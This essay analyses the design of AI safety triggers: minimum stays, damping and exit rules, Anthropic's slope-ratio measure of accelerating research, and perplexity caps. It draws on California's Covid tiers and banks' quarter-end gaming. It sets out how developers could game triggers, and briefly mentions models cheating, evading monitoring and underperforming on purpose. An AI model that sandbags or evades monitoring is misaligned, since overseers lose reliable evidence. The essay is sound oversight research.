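In August 2020 California introduced the Blueprint for a Safer Economy, which put each county into one of four tiers according to its rate of new Covid-19 cases and share of positive tests, with more limits on businesses in stricter tiers. Mt. San Antonio College's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020) summarises the rules. Officials assessed counties every Tuesday, using seven-day averages for a week that had ended eight days earlier. A county had to spend at least three weeks in a tier and meet the next tier's criteria in two consecutive assessments before it could loosen restrictions, and it could move only one tier at a time.

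Mark Ghaly, the state's health secretary, based the minimum stay on the time a change takes to appear in the data. Hagerty (2020) reports that an earlier reopening had shown that "two weeks wasn't enough", because the effects took a full incubation period and a little longer to become visible. An AI developer can set its minimum stay the same way. If it retrains a model to stop it from cheating and needs two months of use to see whether that worked, it should keep its monitoring in place for at least those two months.

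California also required two consecutive weeks of worse results before moving a county into a stricter tier. With the lag in the data, a sudden rise could take about three weeks to change a county's tier. If cases were doubling every two weeks, they would nearly triple in that time.

In November 2020 cases rose so fast that the state abandoned much of this damping. Officials could now tighten restrictions on any day of the week, act on one week of data instead of two, and move a county by more than one tier, and businesses had to comply the next day (CASBO, *Gov. Newsom Applies Emergency Brakes on State's Blueprint for Reopening*, 2020). Officials also used the latest reliable data instead of seven-day averages (BCLP, *California Pulls the Emergency Brake on Re-Opening*, 2020), and the rate of increase became a key consideration (San Joaquin County Public Health Services order, 2020).

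On 16 November, California moved 28 counties back into the strictest tier, and San Francisco, Napa and Humboldt fell two levels at once (CapRadio, 2020). The next day, 94.1% of Californians were in the strictest tier (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Announces New Immediate Actions to Curb COVID-19 Transmission*, 2020).

This didn't end the surge. On 3 December, California announced another stay-at-home order for any region with less than 15% of its intensive-care beds available, and in January it was still recording an "unprecedented surge", according to the State of California's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*. These events don't show how much the slow entry rule contributed, because cases were rising across the country and the state might have needed the December order anyway. But officials clearly found the rule too slow once cases accelerated, and they had to rewrite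 it during an emergency. A developer can avoid having to make such a change mid-emergency by including a fast entry route from the start.

By spring 2021, California was again waiting for two bad weeks before tightening COVID-19 restrictions. It still required three weeks at the current level and two good weeks before loosening them.

### Which exits are legitimate

If a model hasn't changed, a lower score isn't enough reason to leave the stricter safeguards. Suppose a model scores 62 one month and 57 the next on a capability test with a danger level of 60. The second score alone would imply a 16% chance that the model's true level is at or above 60, but both scores together imply a 41% chance. The older score is just as informative as the newer one, so the developer should average all the scores. After the 62, it would take five scores of 57 to bring the chance below 5%.

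Even five low scores may not justify leaving the stricter safeguards if the high score came from a better prompt. Once the developer has evidence that the high score was wrong, it should run a new test, making at least as much effort as before to bring out the capability and choosing the method before seeing the results.

Stronger outside defences are another good reason, because they raise the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders reliably, a model that helped people plan a biological attack would add less risk than it does now. California applied similar reasoning to its COVID-19 tiers, shifting the thresholds from March 2021 as vaccination spread, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*. One change depended on giving 4 million doses in the communities the state had prioritised,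 so it relied on protection people had already received rather than on a forecast. The state ended the tier system on 15 June 2021.

Before moving the threshold, a developer should also check that the new defences are already working, and it should allow for noise in the scores. If better defences raise the danger level from 60 to 66, a model with a single score of 62 still has a 9% chance of a true score of 66 or higher, so the developer should test it further before removing any safeguards. If the defences later weaken, the old danger level applies again.

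A developer may also replace a safeguard with a cheaper one that works as well. A low incident rate under the old safeguard isn't enough to show that the replacement works as well, so the developer has to test the replacement directly. To be 95% confident that incidents happen in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, it needs about 3,000 runs with the replacement and no incidents. OpenAI likewise tested Astra's new safeguards before restarting its largest training run.

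### How hard should it be to leave?

One reason to make exit difficult is that removing needed safeguards can do far more harm than keeping unneeded ones. The developer also benefits from leaving, and it often runs the tests that decide whether it may. ARTICLE 19's *EU Court of Justice* makes a similar argument about platforms in the Stripchat case, where the free-expression group wants the Commission to investigate thoroughly any attempt to avoid designation. AI developers may save little by leaving anyway, as was probably the case with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

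Safeguards that can never end also make developers reluctant to adopt them. Suppose a month without needed safeguards is 20 times as bad as a month with unneeded ones. If both errors last one month, a developer following the cost-ratio rule should act when the probability of danger exceeds 5%. This threshold rises to 23% if a false alarm lasts six months instead, and to 55% if it lasts two years. A developer that expects to be stuck with its safeguards for two years would therefore wait until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous.

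This argument is weaker when capability is rising quickly, because a model that doesn't need the safeguards today may soon have a successor that does. It is stronger for older models, when progress has stalled, or when rates of misbehaviour really have fallen. Permanent restrictions also keep hindering legitimate work, for example when filters block vaccine researchers' questions.

A review date is a reasonable compromise, provided the policy specifies what happens if nobody reaches a decision. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission impose emergency measures on large platforms for up to three months, with extensions of no more than three months. The measures lapse unless the Commission renews them, which prevents a short emergency from giving it permanent powers. Safeguards on a dangerous model should instead stay until someone approves their removal, because otherwise they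 could lapse just because a review meeting was missed.

If the review finds a good reason to relax the safeguards, the developer can remove them one at a time, starting with the ones it can restore fastest. It can also begin with a small group of vetted users and watch for problems for at least as long as they usually take to appear. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, don't allow such a trial because the developer can't undo them. It should publish weights only on evidence that would justify having no safeguards at all.

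## Testing a smoothed indicator on real data: Anthropic's measure of accelerating progress

Most of the calculations so far have used invented scores, but since April 2026 Anthropic has published enough about one real smoothed indicator, the slope ratio, to show how it behaves in practice. The slope ratio is the recent pace of improvement in Claude models divided by the earlier pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced it to help decide whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, which is the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Mythos Preview was a hard first case because it had improved on earlier models by much more than usual.

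### Calculating the ratio

Anthropic works in four steps:

1. It gives each model a single score, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.
2. It keeps only the Claude models that set a new record, each in its highest-scoring configuration.
3. It picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones.
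4. It divides the later slope by the earlier slope.

Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of the pace after the breakpoint to the pace before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. A trigger set at a ratio of 2 would therefore have fired with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 but not at Opus 4.5.

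Anthropic calculated error bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. In June, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a range from 156.2 to 162.8. These bars are probably too narrow, because the random selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items moves the result only half as much as replacing the whole set would. If Anthropic's benchmarks are a sample of the many it could have chosen, the true uncertainty may be about twice as large as the bars show.

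Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which widened its error bar.

Anthropic checked the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also ran a sensible back-test, recalculating the index as of each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. When explaining the method, Anthropic says the removals confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable, but in its conclusion it says the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. It published no figures that would let a reader choose between these descriptions.

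### Why so few models give an unstable slope

Although 300 models help to set the scale, only nine Claude models lie on the trend, and the later line may rest on just two or three of them. The error in a fitted slope is

slope error = error in each score / √(sum of squared gaps between each release date and the average date)

Suppose three models come out at even intervals over five months, and each score has an error of 2 points. The first and last release dates are each 2.5 months from the average date, and the middle one falls on it. In years, the squared distances from the average date add up to 2 × (2.5/12)² = 0.087. The square root is 0.29, so the slope error is 2/0.29, or about 7 points a year.

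This is close to Anthropic's situation with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The 95% range around the slope after the breakpoint, 28.8 points a year, would run from about 15 to 42. The ratio of the new pace to the old would run from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the pace might not have increased at all, or it might have nearly tripled. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope comes from a line through the last two models, released two months apart, and has an error of about 17 points a year, which is more than the old pace.

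Release dates add to the problem. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and announced it on 7 April. If Anthropic had dated the model from its first internal use, the gap after Opus 4.6 would have been 19 days instead of 61, and a line between the two models would have been more than three times as steep.

Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if general capabilities aren't improving faster, AI can't be making them improve faster. But with three models, the measured ratio would fall below 1.5 about 13% of the time even if the pace of improvement had truly doubled, so a low ratio isn't conclusive.

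The ratio also can't distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year, a new record-setting model comes out every two and a half months, and the third model scores 5.8 points above the old trend. Later models then improve from there at the old pace. The table compares the average ratio in this case with the ratio after a permanent doubling of the pace.

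| Models on the later line | Months they span | Ratio if the pace doubled | Ratio after a single jump | Standard error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.12 |

With three models, a single jump looks almost exactly like a doubled pace. The two differ by two standard errors only after about five models, spread over ten months. Anthropic therefore had a good statistical reason to wait for more models, but if the pace had doubled, those ten months would have brought 20 months of progress at the old pace.

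### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this mainly on daily use of the model rather than on the index. The official in charge of the policy judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

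Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that the bend in the trend didn't reflect a doubling caused by AI. One was that it could trace the gains to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the research is sensitive, so it gave outside reviewers more detail.

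Another reason was that early claims about the model had proved overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it concentrated on positive claims. Checking those claims could not reveal contributions that staff had overlooked.

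Anthropic's third argument was that it was applying a backward-looking measure to a forward-looking threshold. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model. Even if AI had caused the bend, Anthropic argued, the models responsible would be earlier ones, not Mythos Preview, which was the model being assessed.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that this "seems backward", because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more. Greenblatt considers this a fairly minor problem with the system card, but it matters for the design of a trigger. Anthropic is right about which models the slope measures. But it wants the threshold to catch a feedback loop early, so evidence that the previous generation had started one would be a reason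 to act sooner. An indicator that lags by one generation detects the loop late and therefore needs a wider safety margin.

The fourth argument concerned productivity. When Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, the average answer was about four times. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so progress speeds up by much less than productivity. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

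### How much productivity would double the pace?

Greenblatt disputes both the 4 and the 40. The survey question is ambiguous. Under its most demanding reading, a 4 means that AI helps as much as having every employee work at four times normal speed on everything, including meetings. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the multiplier under that reading is about 1.55.

To convert faster work into faster progress, Greenblatt uses this rough formula:

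pace of research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research runs 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the rest, so overall progress runs about 1.75 times as fast. Staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, not 40, to double the rate of overall progress.

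The disagreement depends largely on the exponent for staff. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which puts the required speed-up between about 4 and 21. Anthropic's estimate of 40 would need an exponent of about 0.25. But Greenblatt's lower guess for the current staff speed-up, 1.55, also makes Anthropic's conclusion more plausible, since it would raise overall progress by only about 18%. Anthropic may well have been right that the pace hadn't doubled, but greatly overestimated how far away a doubling was.

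Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded to this calculation directly, but in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 it described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses and warned against expecting reliable figures from people's quick reactions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, used the amount of code written at Anthropic to estimate how much AI had raised researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5 to allow for wordier code and for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The true figure could be below 2 if these effects are large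 enough.

Kwa also points out a risk in counting only the acceleration that AI causes. Computing power is also growing, roughly tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents for research alone, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. If computing power grew eightfold in the two years before that happened, research would be running about five times as fast by the time Anthropic's threshold was met. Anthropic counts only AI's contribution because it wants to detect a feedback loop and not simply a larger budget, but oversight has to keep up with the total pace.

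### What the next models showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. The old trend was rising by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. In May, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either, so it had no effect on the ratio.

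Leaving out weaker models makes sense for measuring how capable the best model is, but it discards useful evidence about whether research has sped up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took the result to mean that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. If so, a company that switches to a larger class of model gets a one-time jump, while smaller models stay on the old trend line. Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview itself sped up research, because the two came out close together.

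The next record came in June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put Mythos 5 at 161.3 points, about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line than Mythos Preview was. It concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and then continued at its earlier slope.

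Anthropic had also changed its test. It included Mythos 5 in the slope calculation, but the text of the system card gives no updated ratio and uses the distance from the old line instead. Distance is arguably the better measure, because it responds differently to a jump than to a change of pace. But Anthropic made the change after the original test gave a worrying result, and an auditor should question that timing even if the new test is better.

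Anthropic also used judgement in deciding which models counted as records. Claude Opus 5, released that summer, scored 162.1, nominally the highest yet. Anthropic left it out of the ratio as a non-frontier model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. By that standard Mythos 5 shouldn't have counted either, since its error bar overlapped heavily with Mythos Preview's. Including Opus 5 would probably have changed the slope very little, but a trigger needs a rule that doesn't depend on a judgement about each model. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model above the old trend, and Anthropic described the picture as "not conclusive".

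In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 added another record and recalculated the older scores.

| Model | Score when announced (95% range) | Score as of September (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

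The scores as announced suggest that progress had stalled by September, but the recalculated scores show a steady rise. Each new set of models and benchmarks alters the whole calculation, which changes existing scores. Mythos 5 lost 1.8 points, about seven weeks of progress at the old pace. An auditor should therefore compare only scores from the same recalculation, and keep the announced scores for back-tests.

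Anthropic now called the jump at Mythos Preview a "one-time event". The scores support this moderately well. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a total gain of 4.9 points in 21 weeks. The old pace would have produced 5.5 points, and a doubled pace 11. The published error bars imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for the total, so the gain is close to the old pace and nearly two standard errors below a doubled one. If the true errors are twice as large, the gain is less than one standard error below a doubled pace.

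The data gained by waiting therefore made a sustained doubling since April less likely but didn't rule it out. The gap between the two predictions grows by 1.1 points each month, so further models should make the answer clearer. But the index measures only how capable the models are, so it can't show whether AI or people caused a change.

### What was at stake during the wait

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. This did not address the risk that the model would accelerate research, which comes mainly from its use inside the company. Staff had been using it since February, six weeks before Anthropic published the slope ratio. By May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

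If the pace had doubled in April, the 21 weeks until the September system card would have brought about ten months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic would have kept treating the threshold as uncrossed during that time. Outsiders would have waited longer, because the August Risk Report covered only the period up to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

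Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, even though Anthropic had more data. In September, Anthropic said it was less confident because models had outgrown its most concrete tests and because it was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". It added that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. It also believed that using AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current pace, but its policy doesn't count maintaining the pace as crossing the threshold.

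The August report also described an internal model, "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress, but had improved greatly on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. An average of hundreds of benchmarks dilutes a gain in the few skills that matter most for the threshold.

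METR found a similar contrast when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did so well on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model that METR saw signs of above-trend progress in some skills relevant to AI research. But it was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning, and METR thought it was probably unable to fully automate projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspected that staff who estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview had overestimated it.

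The slope ratio would work better as an early alert than as the final test. With three models, an alert at 1.5 would catch a true doubling about 87% of the time and give a false alarm about 13% of the time if the pace hadn't changed. Any ratio in Anthropic's April range would have triggered it. Instead of waiting for more models before changing anything, the developer could then have restricted the new model's use in AI research while it gathered evidence about the cause. For the alert to be useful, the developer would have to fix the breakpoint, the dating of models and the definition of a record before seeing the next score.

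## Checking whether the delay can be exploited

A room can't time its warming to suit the thermostat. An AI developer can plan around its own trigger, because it usually wrote the rule and often runs the tests. A delay is exploitable when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The party under test knows the rule.
2. It controls when the tests happen or what goes into them.
3. It gains something for as long as the trigger hasn't fired.
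4. Nobody can take that gain back afterwards.

Removing any one of these conditions solves most of the problem. For example, if outsiders choose the test dates and the version to test, knowing the rule does little to help the developer. With AI, the last condition is the hardest to remove. A fine can recover revenue, but a developer that spends three extra months using a dangerous model for research keeps what it has learned.

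### What developers could do, and what they have done

A developer that can choose its averaging window after seeing the scores can make a rising capability look lower than it is. In the running example, where capability rises by 2 points a month, a nine-month average is 8 points below the latest true level. The table lists this and three other choices that could delay a trigger.

| What the developer chooses | How it could gain | What the public record shows |
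|---|---|---|
| Test dates | A model finished just after a test may run for months before the next one | Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024, to avoid rushed testing |
| Averaging window | A longer window gives a lower reading while capability rises | No known case of a developer switching windows to avoid a trigger |
| Breakpoint | A different starting model can halve the measured speed-up | Anthropic's slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, and it published the range |
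| Size of each release | Many small updates may each be too minor to reassess | No known case; Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed |

Nothing in the last column shows that a company tried to avoid a trigger. But companies do have an incentive to avoid triggers, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its pause commitment.

Persistence rules are especially easy to exploit. If a trigger needs three high scores in a row, a developer can keep it from ever firing by running one weak test every third month, however capable the model becomes. With a single-score trigger, the developer would have to weaken every test. With a four-month average, lowering every third score by 10 points would lower the average by at most 5 points and delay the trigger by no more than about two and a half months.

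### Banks at the end of the quarter

The best evidence that companies exploit this kind of rule comes from banking. A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total exposures, which are roughly everything it has lent or invested, so it can raise the ratio by reducing its exposures. Where regulators look only at the last day of the quarter, a bank can reduce its exposures for that day, increase them again the next morning and still profit from larger exposures the rest of the time.

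The easiest place to check for this is the repo market, where banks borrow cash for short periods against securities such as government bonds. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) used confidential transaction records from a large part of the US market and found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from it at each quarter-end, about a tenth of the total. That was more than twice the $76 billion by which the same market shrank during the 2008 financial crisis.

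The Bank for International Settlements found in its *Annual Economic Report* (2018) that the swings grew after banks began disclosing their leverage ratios under Basel III in 2015. The year-end drop in major euro area banks' repo borrowing rose from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion. The pattern was strongest where regulators used quarter-end figures. US regulators used averages over the quarter, so American banks had much less to gain from shrinking for a day. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because some countries also taxed banks on their year-end balance sheets.

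In 2017 Britain began switching its largest banks to reporting averages, at first of month-end figures and later of daily ones. Kotidis and van Horen (2018), in *Repo market functioning*, found that the dealers affected by the tighter rule cut back their repo business with smaller clients. The requirement had started to constrain the dealers on ordinary days, as a regulator would want, but some of the burden fell on their clients.

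### Why averaging can make gaming harder

Suppose a bank has $40 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of exposures, so its leverage ratio is 4%. If it sheds $100 billion of exposures for the last day of a 90-day quarter, the quarter-end ratio rises to 4.44%. A ratio based on daily averages barely moves, because average exposures fall by only about $1.1 billion. To raise the average ratio to 4.44%, the bank would have to stay smaller all quarter, which would make it safer.

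Averaging has the same advantage for an AI trigger, but its drawback is larger because capability is rising. If the developer in the running example lowers one score by *m* points, a four-month average falls by only *m*/4, but it also lags by 3 points. The average is therefore higher than the lowered score only when *m* is more than 4. Averaging protects against one heavily manipulated test, but it makes the reading less accurate when the distortion is small, and it doesn't correct for a developer that uses weak prompts every month.

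Averaging across questions and checkpoints within one round of testing avoids the lag and makes it harder to influence the result by picking one convenient version.

### Discretion can delay a trigger too

A filter's delay is calculable, but many policies also let the company decide what its own commitment requires, which can postpone action for much longer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and reduce what its own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering them, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other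 developer. These conditions make it difficult for OpenAI to lower its safeguards secretly, but the least careful company can still influence how much protection the others provide.

Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. The company has presented such adjustments as a way to keep its safety buffer large enough when progress is fast. A developer also has good reason to raise a threshold that proves too cautious, since otherwise every later model would trigger the same alert. But raising it reduces the margin. If the developer in the running example moved its alert from 45 to 52 after a score of 47, the margin would fall from about 15 points to 8 and no longer cover the five months the developer may need to respond.

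Anthropic has changed its policy about once every four months on average, so the policy could change before a trigger has gathered the six months of evidence it needs. Some changes came close to when the old wording would have applied. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company has always said that it would revise the policy as it learned more, and a rule written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026. Still, when the company changes a rule just before a deadline, an auditor can't easily tell whether it is correcting the rule or backing away from a commitment.

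Unpredictability makes case-by-case judgement hard to plan around when the judge is independent, as a tax inspector is of a taxpayer. This is the usual defence of such judgement, but it fails when the developer is also the judge, because the developer knows how it is likely to decide. A fixed, published filter is easier to plan around in theory, but outsiders can calculate when it should have fired and notice if nothing happened.

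Judgement can also be faster than a formula, as it was when OpenAI restricted Astra. The two are compatible if officials may use their judgement to act earlier than the formula requires, but not later.

### A smoother indicator: the perplexity proposal

Changing the indicator is another way to deal with noise. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Then

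loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, puts the loss for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the losses for its latest models below 0.8. Lower losses are better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45%.

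Perplexity is useful for a trigger because each document contains many predictions and each prediction earns partial credit, so chance should affect the result less than it affects a score on a few hundred pass-or-fail questions. A less noisy indicator needs less damping and can fire sooner. Perplexity is still subject to error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of held-out data, which is text kept out of training so that the model couldn't have memorised it. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thought this was possible but doubtful.

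Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

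Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly increase capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

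| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some text that really occurs. An auditor would spot this immediately,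 but subtler changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would be harder to judge.

Even an innocent change in how text is split into tokens can alter the loss per token. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 300. The loss per token is 1.2 if a developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, and 1.5 if it splits the passage into 200 longer ones. Measuring loss per character removes this problem, but the two companies' published curves still aren't comparable, because each company used its own data.

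Developers have an incentive to game the measure only once somebody sets a limit. They normally want a low loss, and OpenAI had no reason to make its earlier models look worse. Under a cap, a high loss would let a company keep training. A measure's good record before it becomes a limit is therefore weak evidence that it will stay reliable afterwards.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and found evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

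In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among 19 reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the best such models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. A cap could therefore at most halve the pace of progress; the 95% range for the share that would remain is 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages.

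Progress can also accumulate unseen. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the same problem in Kaplan's reply. Capability could jump once the cap ended or if a company broke it. In the running example, a six-month cap that halved the pace would leave capability 6 points lower than it would have been without the cap. If the developer recovered all 6 points in its next training run, it would use up three months' worth of safety margin at once. This meets the conditions for exploitation, because the company gains knowledge during the delay that can't be taken away afterwards.

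Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard. That seems right if the limit serves only as one reason to stop. Kaplan notes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability and no maximum. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model needs stricter safeguards, so perplexity could be part of an entry rule. It should never be part of an exit rule, because a high loss is no evidence that a model can do without those safeguards.

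Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several indicators is harder to game than using one only if any of them can set off the trigger alone. If the trigger requires all of them, the developer needs to suppress just one. Letting any indicator set off the trigger causes more false alarms, though. Three independent indicators that each give a false alarm 5% of the time would together give at least one about 14% of the time.

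### Safeguards against exploitation

A developer can decide the test schedule, the averaging window, the choice of models and the treatment of failed runs before it sees any scores, but some of these choices will turn out to be mistakes. One solution is to apply hysteresis to the policy itself. A change that tightens the rule would take effect at once, while a change that loosens it would apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. The developer could then correct a bad rule but couldn't loosen it for a model that was about to cross the threshold.

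Publishing the raw scores lets outsiders recalculate the result with another window or breakpoint. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, similarly decided in 2019 that large banks should disclose daily averages for some exposures alongside their quarter-end figures. Some AI scores are too sensitive to publish in detail, particularly for biological weapons. Published scores also don't show whether the developer never ran a test or abandoned it halfway, so an auditor needs a log of every test that started.

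Outside testers can examine the evidence behind the published figures if the developer gives them access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. Testers usually need the developer's consent for such access, which could make them reluctant to deliver bad news. Kaplan proposes placing auditors inside the companies and suggests that regulators' scrutiny might deter gaming, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A model may also underperform on purpose, so even an honest developer and an independent tester can get a score that is too low.

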